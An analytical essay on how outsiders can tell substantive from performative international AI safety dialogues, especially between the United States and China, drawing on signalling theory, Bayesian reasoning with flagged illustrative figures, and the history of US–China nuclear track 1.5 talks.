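# How to tell substantive from performative AI safety dialogue between countries

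## What AI safety dialogues between countries are and what they are for

An international AI safety dialogue is a meeting, or more often a series of meetings, where people from different countries discuss how advanced AI could do serious harm and what might prevent it. The agenda may include terrorists using an AI model to build a biological weapon, AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. Most attention goes to talks between the United States and China, whose laboratories build the leading systems and whose governments do not trust each other. Scientists, former officials, diplomats and company executives from the two countries have held such talks since about 2019, mostly behind closed doors. Outsiders get a summary of a few lines, occasionally a joint statement, and often nothing, so they have little evidence for judging whether the participants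 did any real work.

### Who sits at the table

Diplomats sort these meetings into tracks. Track I talks are between governments, and the delegates speak for their countries. The US and Chinese governments held such talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Track II talks include only non-officials, such as academics, retired officials and company scientists. *Track 2 Dialogues*, a 2023 review by Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar for the United States Institute of Peace, puts the typical size at 15 to 20 people. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security.

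Track 1.5 dialogues lie in between. Officials attend in a private capacity, alongside people with no government post. The China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue began in 2023 and met for the third time in Beijing on 25 August 2026. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), it brought together Chinese agencies and think tanks and American participants, including the Asia Society, to discuss AI and trade.

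R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, gave the usual reasons governments want unofficial (track II) talks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026): experts can explore where two countries' policies might overlap while both governments keep "total deniability", and serving officials rarely have time to do this themselves. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* similarly assigns to governments the matters closest to national security, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping them from non-state actors, and recommends that track II talks take up approaches that are still new.

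The line between official and unofficial dialogue is less clear on the Chinese side. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government, on average, than American participants. Their example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading AI developer funded by the central and city governments. Scientists at such an institution probably have less freedom to say something new, but a better chance of being heard by someone in government.

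### Why outsiders see so little

Many unofficial talks run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Guest and colleagues recommend the rule to organisers because people speak more freely under it, and because others can consider a good proposal without associating it with whoever first made it. They also suggest that organisers consider keeping some or all participants' names private. They concede that confidentiality can damage accountability, and they think it may do more harm than good in meetings between governments.

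Governments seldom use the rule among themselves. Instead, each side publishes a readout, its own summary of the meeting, and outsiders compare the two. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with its next exchange "in November 2026". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions and explains that super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI. The texts otherwise nearly match, and neither gives an agenda.

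### The main dialogues

- The Brookings–Tsinghua talks on AI and national security (track II, since about 2019) bring together American and Chinese experts, former officials among them. They produce ideas that the two governments may take up or ignore.
- The International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS (track II, since October 2023), gather senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere and end in joint public statements. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* names the conveners of the first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page from the research group FAR.AI, lists further meetings in Beijing in March 2024 and Venice that September. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, held another in Shanghai in July 2025 with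 the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.
- The official US–China talks (track I) had their first meeting in Geneva in May 2024, then lapsed for two years until the presidents agreed in May 2026 to revive them. Their visible products are readouts and announcements by the leaders. The latest is a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, described while it was still a proposal.
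- Britain and China opened an official AI dialogue in 2025. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, had only a brief Chinese summary to go on, because London published no readout.
- Singapore's exchanges on AI safety (2025 and May 2026) produce lists of research priorities. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, published by the OECD's AI observatory, counts more than 100 experts from 11 countries behind the 2025 list. People from Fudan University, Huawei and Japan's AI Safety Institute appear among the names in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus* (2026).

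Nobody keeps an official register of these dialogues. In May 2024, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported eight track 1.5 and track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two of the eight dealt mainly with the safety of the most advanced systems. By comparison, the United States and China alone had at least 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects. Most participants were foreign-policy and military experts, with fewer scientists and company representatives. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, cites a more recent Concordia AI figure of 12 track II dialogues between China and the West in a September 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The number has probably grown, but the earlier count also included track 1.5 dialogues, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

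### How talks could lower risk

Dialogue between countries can make AI systems safer only through what people do afterwards, mostly in their own countries. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan argues that the most important safety measures are those the United States and China each take domestically, rather than agreements between them.

Guest and colleagues describe in detail how a dialogue might influence such measures. They wrote for organisers of track II meetings between American and Chinese AI scientists. They drew on their own experience, handbooks of unofficial diplomacy, the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the hazards of genetic engineering, and the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms. The mechanisms they propose are plausible and have some historical support, but none of this evidence measures what an AI dialogue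 achieves, and in October 2023 there was very little to measure.

The simplest way dialogues can help is by giving participants a better understanding of a danger, so that they make better decisions in their own laboratories and ministries. Even basic terms need clarifying. The Chinese term 人工智能安全 (*rengong zhineng anquan*) covers both AI safety, meaning protection against harm that AI systems cause, and AI security, meaning protection of the systems themselves against attack. Two delegations can therefore agree to promote it while meaning different things. Guest and colleagues suggest that experts from both countries compile glossaries together, partly for the glossaries themselves and partly to practice working together.

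Talks also give participants someone to call. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other, as Concordia AI reports in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (AI Safety in China). Minutes might matter in that situation, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing should be in the habit of talking before it arises. Formal hotlines have a discouraging record. Kimmel recalls that when the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart during the 2023 spy-balloon affair, using a telephone link meant for such moments, the Chinese military did not connect the call. A commentator on China-US Focus doubts the value of an AI hotline for much the same reason. Personal contacts may work a little better, though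 experts will probably not answer either if their government has ordered them not to.

A proposal can fail in a track II meeting without either government losing face. If an American suggests that both countries notify each other of certain AI accidents, a Chinese colleague can explain on the spot which ministry would object and why. According to the same China-US Focus commentary, past expert exchanges on AI and military security worked through case studies and simulated incidents, which reveal gaps that a discussion of principles would miss.

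Another purpose of dialogue is reassurance. Testing a model thoroughly before release takes time, and a developer who believes that rivals abroad will skip the tests is tempted to skip them too. Both might prefer that everyone test, yet still test too little because each expects the other not to. Guest and colleagues think a readout could ease this problem. When experts from both countries publicly endorse the same concern, each side learns that the other is worried, and knows that the other has learned the same about it. How much this helps depends on whether people believe the statements, since it is easy to profess concern.

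Practitioners disagree about how much official talks can achieve. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had experience of government dialogues with China, and six people active in track II or AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on these topics would be valuable, but the former officials put the chance of a productive dialogue above one half for only two of them, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. A survey of thirteen people, most of them Kimmel's own contacts, cannot settle the question, but the gap is a reason for some caution when organisers of unofficial talks describe their prospects.

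Talks can also do damage. Guest and colleagues worry that participants might share knowledge of how to build more powerful systems, or go home more excited about the race than worried about the risks. Officials or the public might also see participants as consorting with an adversary, and the most safety-minded experts would then lose influence.

### Why parties may want to talk and do nothing

All these mechanisms assume that somebody wants a result. Kimmel, who favours talks, grants that the American and Chinese sides "may well have reasons to want to talk but do nothing", and names three such reasons.

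One reason for these dialogues is that leaders need something to announce. When two presidents meet while their countries are fighting over tariffs and chips, their staffs have to find something they can agree on, and a promise of more talks about AI commits neither side to much. Ryan Hass, a former official now at Brookings, observed that Trump and Xi knew they would meet again in September when they announced the new AI talks in May 2026, and so created an expectation of "some semblance of progress" by then. A deadline like that can push officials to prepare seriously, but it can just as easily lead them only to draft a paragraph for the next announcement.

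Another motive is to look like a responsible power. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former member of the Biden administration recalls that Beijing was at first unreceptive to AI talks. By this account, Chinese leaders became more willing once they saw that the world expected leadership from the two strongest countries and that taking part had little downside. This is an American's reading of Chinese motives, but the same reasoning could apply to other countries.

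Finally, talks can delay binding rules, because a government facing demands for a treaty can reply that discussions are under way. American hawks, in Kimmel's summary, believe that Beijing gains from long negotiations because they leave things as they are. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicts that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and concludes that only a narrow dialogue combined with heavy pressure through export controls makes sense. On the Chinese side, Kimmel cites a state-media article accusing Washington of mixing up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

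Some parties join a dialogue for reasons other than improving safety or appearing to. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes the poor result in Geneva partly to mismatched aims, since the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials value the talks for what Washington learns about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

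Talks can also fail even when everyone present means well. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices with some part in governing advanced AI. None of them is clearly responsible for evaluating models, let alone for diplomacy about them, and China has a similar problem. Delegates may agree on something sensible and then find that nobody in their own government has the authority to carry it out.

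### Substantive and performative

It is more useful to sort dialogues by what they produce than by their participants' motives, which are hidden, usually mixed, and do not determine the outcome. A substantive dialogue changes what its participants or their institutions know, plan or do about AI risk. A performative dialogue mainly produces the appearance of engagement, whatever its participants intend.

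These are the ends of a scale, and most real dialogues fall somewhere between them. Dialogues also move along the scale over time. Hass says that some rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks seemed to make no progress at all and that productivity then rose in steps, so a single dull meeting is weak evidence about a series. A missing document is also weak evidence. Fisher and colleagues distinguish dialogues that aim at proposals for official use from dialogues that aim at trust and understanding between the participants. They cite an earlier survey of more than 100 dialogues funded by the Institute of Peace, in which over 30 per cent sought proposals and more than half sought to build relationships. A meeting of the second kind may change what people know and leave nothing for outsiders to read.

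A substantive dialogue does not necessarily make the world safer. The Pugwash scientists did serious work on nuclear arms control, but in the 1960s Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance from them because, according to Guest and colleagues, it feared that political opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. The scientists therefore could not influence American policy through the administration at that time.

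The Washington summit of September 2026, by contrast, was largely ceremonial, but the two governments agreed there to establish the channel for AI incidents. A Manila Times report, reprinted by ChinaTechNews.com as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), described the summit as "marked more by pomp than substance". Its other results included coal purchases and two pandas for an American zoo. The unanswered call of 2023 is reason enough to doubt that the channel will work under strain, but officials now have a mandate to decide who staffs it and what counts as an incident.

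## Why some indicators carry information and others do not

Outsiders have to judge how substantive a dialogue is from what they can observe, such as a joint statement, a second meeting or a shared test of an AI model. An observation is an indicator if it is more likely when the dialogue is substantive than when it is performative, or the reverse. If it is equally likely in both cases, it is not evidence either way, however impressive it looks. Economists and political scientists have studied the closely related problem of how to judge a claim by someone who may have a reason to lie since the 1970s.

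### When talk is cheap

In game theory, cheap talk means messages that are as easy to send when false as when true. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain its limits with a job applicant called Sally. An employer has one demanding job and one undemanding job, and wants to match the job to Sally's ability, which only she knows. If an able Sally would enjoy the demanding job and a less able Sally would be miserable in it, the employer can ask her, because she has no reason to lie. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the employer will learn nothing from her answer.

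Most public statements about AI safety reveal little about whether a government intends to restrain its laboratories or only wants to look responsible. Both kinds of government want the world to believe that they take the risks seriously, so both will sign a sentence about keeping AI safe and under human control.

Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want some of the same things. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), the speaker can reveal everything when their interests are identical, but talk conveys nothing when their interests are directly opposed. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the cases in between and found that a speaker with a moderate reason to exaggerate can still be honest in rough terms.

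Suppose a delegate knows how thoroughly the laboratories in her country test their models, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. She wants her foreign colleagues to believe a figure 0.1 higher than the truth, but not much more, because they might then ask for a demonstration. If she names an exact figure, they will expect some inflation and discount it, so she will inflate it further, and the figure becomes useless. But she can honestly tell them whether the true value is below or above 0.3. If she says "below", they will assume 0.15, the middle of that range, and if she says "above", they will assume 0.65. When the truth is 0.2, she wants them to believe 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, she does best to say "below", which is true. If she wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no dividing line would work, and nothing she said about testing would be credible.

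Vague language does not prove that a dialogue lacks substance, because delegates whose interests partly conflict might not be believed if they spoke more precisely.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) gives another reason why words alone can carry information, even between adversaries. A threat changes how the other state sees the sender, and the other state may act on its new view. A government that understands this risk and makes the threat anyway probably means it. Something similar may be true in AI talks when a delegate says something the other side could use against her country.

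Farrell and Rabin observe that people usually start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Readers of a readout can ask the same question. If a sincere party and an insincere one would both want readers to believe what the readout says, readers can learn very little from it about whether the party that wrote it is sincere.

### Four ways to make a signal costly

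A costly signal is a statement or act that an insincere party would lose too much by making or keeping up. A sincere party need not lose anything by it, because, as Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, the relevant loss is the one a hypothetical dishonest sender would face.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to send such signals. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public commitment that their own citizens will punish them for breaking. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the logic ruling out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every real case.

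*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) classifies signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Fearon had described two kinds: sunk costs, which the sender incurs now whatever it does later, and tied hands, which cost the sender something later only if it breaks its word. Quek adds installment costs, which the sender incurs in the future whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs now but can recover by keeping its word. When the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. A government that builds bomb shelters to back up a threat incurs a reducible cost, because the shelters will reduce its losses if it goes to war.

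Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The paper's examples are government and company policies, but each has a counterpart in international talks.

CSET's examples of tying hands include public commitments to test and evaluate AI models. Governments in a dialogue tie their hands a little when they name a date. After the Washington summit of September 2026, both governments promised another exchange in or by November. A government that misses a date it named will be expected to explain why, whereas a promise of "further exchanges" does not commit it to anything.

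CSET suggests large investments in AI testing facilities as an example of a sunk cost. Two institutes would incur such a cost if they bought equipment and hired engineers for a joint testing facility before they knew whether the talks would last.

Installment costs are those a government must keep paying, such as the cost of verifying AI systems over time and of running tools that track chip use in data centres. The equivalent in a dialogue is a channel for AI incidents with trained staff on duty day and night. Announcing the channel costs almost nothing, but the staff must be paid every month. Either government can quietly stop paying them, so a channel that still has staff two years later deserves more credit than an announcement.

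CSET's examples of reducible costs include investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand, and commitments to help develop standards. Suppose a developer in each country rewrites its safety tests in a format that the dialogue has proposed. If the two countries adopt the format, each developer recovers the expense because it no longer has to prepare separate tests for two markets. If they drop it, the work is wasted, so a developer that expected the dialogue to fail would be unlikely to start rewriting its tests.

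Most real signals mix several kinds of cost, and CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A laboratory that sends a leading researcher for a week gives up a lot, and much more than a foreign ministry that sends a diplomat for the same time.

### Quek's experiments

In December 2017 Quek tested how far such costs make a threat more believable. The participants were 1,707 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They all read that Country X was threatening to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek assigned each of them at random to one mechanism and to a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

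| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Quek concludes that each mechanism can raise credibility when the costs are high, but that only reducible costs do so when they are low. The results for low costs clearly support this, since a low reducible cost raised the rating by almost a full point and a low cost of any other kind did not raise it at all. The evidence for high costs is weaker for installment costs. The difference between a high installment cost and no cost could easily be chance (p = 0.147), and only the difference between high and low installment costs reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

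The first column also presents a problem, because all four versions describe the same threat when the cost is zero, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone seems to have changed ratings by more than a point, which is more than a high cost did in three of the four experiments. Reducible costs started from the lowest rating, which may explain part of their steep rise.

The experiments tested threats of war between imaginary countries, and a promise to cooperate on AI may work differently. The participants were members of the public, though Quek cites a study in which an elite sample responded to costly signals much as the public did. The most useful result for judging dialogues is that small payments usually added no credibility. This may be because, as Fearon had suggested, a half-hearted signal can reveal that the sender lacks the will to send a larger one. By this reasoning,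 a dialogue that produces only an inexpensive workshop deserves little more credit than one that produces nothing. People may still give it more, since 54 per cent of those who read about a costless threat in the sunk-cost experiment found it credible.

### How costly signals fail

In AI safety talks, each side mostly tries to reassure the other that it is being careful. Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder than threatening, because citizens may punish a leader who backs down from a threat but may not mind one who breaks a promise to a rival. Yoder cites experiments in which leaders faced less political punishment for breaking an assurance than for abandoning a threat, or none at all. However, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a survey experiment in which such punishment, known as audience costs, did make assurances credible.

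Honest states may also hesitate to send the most convincing signals. A country that reduces its forces to reassure one neighbour becomes more vulnerable to another, and a laboratory that opens its safety tests to foreigners may give away commercial secrets. An outsider who sees no such signals should therefore not assume that the parties are insincere.

Patell and Guest examine an extreme case in which the United States might obtain AI powerful enough to dominate its rivals. They ask how it could convince those rivals beforehand that it would not do so, so that they don't start a war to prevent it. Costly signals face two difficulties here. First, a sacrifice that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, the country's intentions may change, because new leaders may want different things and power may change what current leaders want.

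Another reason sunk costs fail in Patell and Guest's model is that a pretender would accept them too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a preventive war would set the United States back 10 units, and that domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. If a signal would prevent the war, the restrained government would give up as much as 10 units to send it. The aggressive government would give up as much as 60, because it would avoid the war and also gain domination, so it could match any signal the restrained government was willing to send. Tied hands could still hold the aggressive government back, but only if the penalty for breaking its word were at least 50, and Patell and Guest doubt that angry voters or offended allies could impose that much. They think reducible costs are more promising. For example, the United States could keep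 some of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that it would lose them if it broke its promise. Even then, the loss might be too small to deter it.

The parties to an ordinary AI dialogue have much less to gain from deception, but outsiders should still compare what a signal requires of a government with what a pretender would gain by sending it. A government that hopes talks will bring relief from export controls may spend a lot to seem serious, while one that only needs a paragraph for a summit communiqué will probably not fund a laboratory. Over a long series of talks, governments may also change, and an expensive commitment by one administration reveals little about the next. Patell and Guest call private diplomatic assurances cheap talk, but they think regular contact provides some evidence of intentions and helps when intentions may have changed,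 because it renews the assurances.

Theories of signalling deal with whether someone is honest, but honest people can hold a dialogue that achieves nothing, so outsiders should also look for traces of work, whether or not anyone meant them as signals. For example, detailed test results are good evidence of work even if the participants' motives were poor, because somebody has to run a test before there are results to publish.

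### From an observation to a probability

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much an observation should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A 25 per cent probability that a dialogue is substantive means odds of 1 to 3, or one third. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds express how likely we think a dialogue is to be substantive rather than performative, before and after an observation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the dialogue is substantive, divided by its probability if the dialogue is performative. Cheap talk has a ratio close to one because both kinds of dialogue produce it. A costly signal has a high ratio because performative dialogues seldom produce it.

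The figures in this paragraph are invented. Suppose that 90 per cent of substantive dialogues issue a joint statement, and that 75 per cent of performative ones do too. Substantive dialogues are then 1.2 times as likely to issue one (90/75). Someone who initially puts the probability that a dialogue is substantive at 25 per cent has starting odds of one third. After reading a joint statement, they should multiply those odds by 1.2, which gives odds of 0.4 and raises the probability only slightly, to about 29 per cent.

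Suppose that institutes from both countries test an AI model together in 40 per cent of substantive dialogues and 5 per cent of performative ones. If there is a joint test, the ratio is 40/5, or 8, and the probability that the dialogue is substantive rises from 25 to about 73 per cent. If there is no joint test, the ratio is 60/95, or about 0.63, and the probability falls to about 17 per cent. The fall is modest because most substantive dialogues in this example have no joint test either.

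The next table repeats the calculation for people who start with other beliefs.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 10% | Starting at 25% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | 1.2 | 12% | 29% | 55% |
| No joint statement | 0.4 | 4% | 12% | 29% |
| Joint technical test | 8 | 47% | 73% | 89% |
| No joint technical test | 0.63 | 7% | 17% | 39% |

If nearly all substantive dialogues issue statements, as these figures assume, a missing statement is more informative than a published one. That assumption may be roughly right for a series like IDAIS, whose meetings normally end with a statement. It would be wrong for a dialogue that aims to build trust and seldom publishes anything, so an outsider should choose different figures for it.

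Secrecy makes the absence of a known joint test weaker evidence, because outsiders can count only the tests they hear about. If half of all joint tests stay secret in both kinds of dialogue, the chance of hearing about one falls to 20 per cent for a substantive dialogue and 2.5 per cent for a performative one. The ratio for a test that becomes public is still 8, but hearing of no test now lowers the probability that the dialogue is substantive only to about 21 per cent, instead of 17.

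### Hoop tests, smoking guns and straws in the wind

In process tracing, a method political scientists use to reconstruct how a particular event came about, a hoop test is one that a true hypothesis should almost always pass. Failing it is strong evidence against the hypothesis, but passing it is only weak evidence in favour. For a dialogue about technical dangers, a reasonable hoop test is whether any participant understands the technology. Suppose such experts are present in 95 per cent of substantive dialogues and 60 per cent of performative ones. If the initial probability that a dialogue is substantive is 25 per cent, the presence of experts raises it to about 35 per cent, and their absence lowers it to about 4 per cent.

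Smoking-gun evidence, by contrast, rarely appears unless the hypothesis is true. Finding it strongly confirms the hypothesis, but it is often missing even when the hypothesis is true. The joint technical test comes close to this kind of evidence, although a performative dialogue could still stage one for publicity. If organisers learned that joint tests impressed outsiders and began to hold token ones, so that 20 per cent of performative dialogues had them, the likelihood ratio would drop from 8 to 2.

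A joint statement with a ratio of 1.2 is a "straw in the wind", meaning evidence that points slightly in one direction but does not settle the question. Several such indicators can add up to stronger evidence, but only if they do not all have the same cause, which makes them difficult to combine. A "doubly decisive" test would settle the question whichever way it came out, but outsiders are unlikely to find one for talks held in private.

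### When nobody knows the probabilities

The numbers above are guesses, because nobody has counted how many performative dialogues issue joint statements or run joint tests. The exact results calculated from them are therefore guesses too, and nobody should report that a real dialogue is 73 per cent likely to be substantive. Some conclusions still hold for almost any reasonable figures.

A joint statement is weak evidence that a dialogue is substantive. Suppose an observer is sure only that at least 60 per cent of performative dialogues issue one. Even if every substantive dialogue did so, joint statements would be at most 100/60, or about 1.7, times as common among substantive dialogues as among performative ones. A joint statement could then raise an observer's belief that a dialogue is substantive from 25 per cent to at most 36 per cent. The evidence could be stronger only if performative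 dialogues often failed to agree on a text, which is unlikely because producing agreeable texts is what they do best.

If joint tests occur in 20 to 60 per cent of substantive dialogues and 2 to 10 per cent of performative ones, they are 2 to 30 times as likely in substantive dialogues. Observing a joint test then raises the probability that a dialogue is substantive from 25 per cent to between 40 and 91 per cent. This range is too wide to support a precise verdict, but even its lower end is above the 36 per cent that a joint statement could reach at best. The absence of a test lowers the probability to between 12 and 23 per cent, which is far from ruling out a substantive dialogue.

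When the evidence is weak, a person's conclusion depends mostly on their starting belief. Two people who put the chance that a dialogue is substantive at 10 and 50 per cent might move to 12 and 55 per cent after reading the same joint statement, which leaves them slightly further apart. They can still agree that the statement was weak evidence and that a joint test would be better.

Other indicators, such as confidentiality, fail this check. Participants may keep a meeting confidential so that they can speak freely, or because they have nothing to show. If an observer can say only that the ratio for confidentiality is between one half and two, a starting belief of 25 per cent that the dialogue is substantive could become anything from 14 to 40 per cent. Until someone finds out which reason is more common, observers should not count confidentiality for or against a dialogue.

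## Candour and departures from official positions

A delegate who departs from their government's public position tells the others something they could not have read at home, while one who only repeats it teaches them very little. Outsiders rarely see such departures, but participants and historians have described three long dialogues in enough detail to show what candour looks like, how long it takes to appear and how it can mislead.

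### What candour costs

Participants show candour when they admit a weakness on their own side. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) reports that in an early round of talks between American and Chinese nuclear experts, the Chinese said their foreign ministry had only "three or four" people working on nuclear proliferation. The other side can later use such an admission, for instance to argue that Beijing does not take proliferation seriously.

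Answering the question that was asked can also be risky. A prepared statement seldom gets anyone into trouble, but a direct answer may reveal a plan or seem to commit a government. Participants who change their position between rounds concede that they were wrong before or that policy at home is shifting, and their counterparts may have notes of what they said last time. Those who disagree with a compatriot show foreigners that the official line has critics at home, and they do so in front of a colleague who may have to write a report on the meeting.

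The risk of departing from an official position depends on who is speaking. An American professor who criticises Washington at a conference risks little, and has often published the same criticism already, while a Chinese officer or a scientist at a state institute may be risking a career. Guest and colleagues point out that Chinese participants' closer ties to their government may also change how foreigners interpret their words.

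Suppose, using invented figures, that American academics criticise their own government's policy in 80 per cent of substantive dialogues and 70 per cent of performative ones, while Chinese officials criticise theirs in 30 and 5 per cent. Criticism from an American academic then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so it is almost worthless as evidence, while criticism from a Chinese official has a ratio of 6. But a government that watches its delegates closely can also instruct them to sound independent. If such instructions raised the figure for Chinese officials in performative dialogues from 5 to 15 per cent, the ratio would fall to 2.

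### The US–China nuclear dialogue

The best-documented case is a series of US-China track 1.5 talks on nuclear weapons. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) reports that think-tank experts, retired officials, and serving officers and diplomats acting in a private capacity met 22 times between 2004 and 2019, half the time in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on the series. The two governments held almost no official talks on the subject in those years.

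In the first rounds, the Chinese delegates arrived with what Santoro and Gromoll, who both took part, call "stilted, pre-cooked talking points". Roberts admits that Americans also recited familiar positions. The two sides spent much of their time on vocabulary. Chinese participants understood "deterrence" to mean something close to blackmail, and looked alarmed when an American spoke of strengthening it. Santoro and Gromoll estimate that the two sides needed four to five years to agree on what such terms meant, and three to five years to trust each other enough to go beyond conference talk.

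Roberts recalls that in 2008 a Chinese debate about nuclear policy "erupted in front of us". China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. The Americans learned that Beijing had held a high-level review of whether to keep the pledge, drop it or attach conditions, because new American weapons were putting pressure on China's small arsenal. From about that time, Chinese participants regularly disagreed with each other during the meetings. Some doubted that the pledge would survive a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces, and some asked whether it covered Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China.

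Positions also changed between rounds. Chinese participants at first vetoed crisis management as a topic, but later agreed to exercises in which fictitious countries faced a nuclear crisis. They also first insisted that they had nothing to learn from American and Soviet arms control, but by 2016 they reported that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had orders to work out how far the United States and Russia would have to cut their arsenals before China could join negotiations.

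An exchange about satellites exposed a dangerous misunderstanding. Chinese participants reasoned that destroying American satellites would calm a conflict, because US forces depend on them, so Washington would have to back down. The Americans replied that such an attack could even lead to a nuclear response. According to Santoro and Gromoll, the Chinese seemed incredulous, and both sides then took the subject much more seriously.

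Some of the bluntest remarks were not candid. PLA participants rejected American assurances about missile defence with the words "We are not idiots", but their complaint was Beijing's official position, so they risked nothing at home by making it. The behaviour of officers from China's missile force is more informative. They stayed away at first, then sat along the back wall and rarely spoke, and eventually came to the table and presented papers.

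If other dialogues take as long as the nuclear series did to get past prepared statements, observers should not treat stock phrases in a young series as a sign that it is performative. The official US–China AI talks and IDAIS are still young by this standard, but the Brookings–Tsinghua talks have had enough time. One nuclear series is too little evidence for a firm timetable, and AI experts who already share a technical vocabulary may need less time.

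### How the series ended

The American side wanted the unofficial talks to prepare the way for official ones. After a presidential summit in 2013, many Chinese participants said they would recommend official talks, but Beijing kept answering that conditions were not ripe. Eventually some on the Chinese side argued that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well. The Americans warned repeatedly that they would not accept unofficial talks as a substitute for official ones.

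The Chinese side postponed the 2018 meeting in Beijing. Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general who contributed a chapter to *Taking Stock*, explains that Washington had just imposed sanctions on a PLA department and its head. Chinese participants also had trouble getting visas, and officials harassed several of them at American airports. In 2019 no missile-force officers came to Hawaii. DTRA gave the Chinese organisers until March 2020 to reschedule the Beijing round, and when they did not, it formally ended the series.

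Roberts adds two reasons on the American side. Each meeting seemed to yield fewer new insights, and officials felt they had to carry out their threat to stop.

### What the participants counted as progress

Santoro and Gromoll call the series a "mixed success". It failed to bring about official talks, which they consider its main purpose for the American side, but the participants came to understand each other much better and formed a lasting network of experts. Roberts, working from much the same record, concludes that the series "exceeded expectations". The verdicts differ mostly because Roberts remembers no clear initial objective beyond "mutual demystification", a phrase taken from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Yao likewise counts shared vocabulary, personal trust and better advice to both governments as achievements.

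Lewis Dunn, another American participant, is harsher in the same volume, complaining that the group kept returning to the same grievances and that each side's briefings on missile defence never led to a joint analysis. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, also found little problem-solving outside the occasional exercise, and said the question of how much the talks really affected policy could not be answered.

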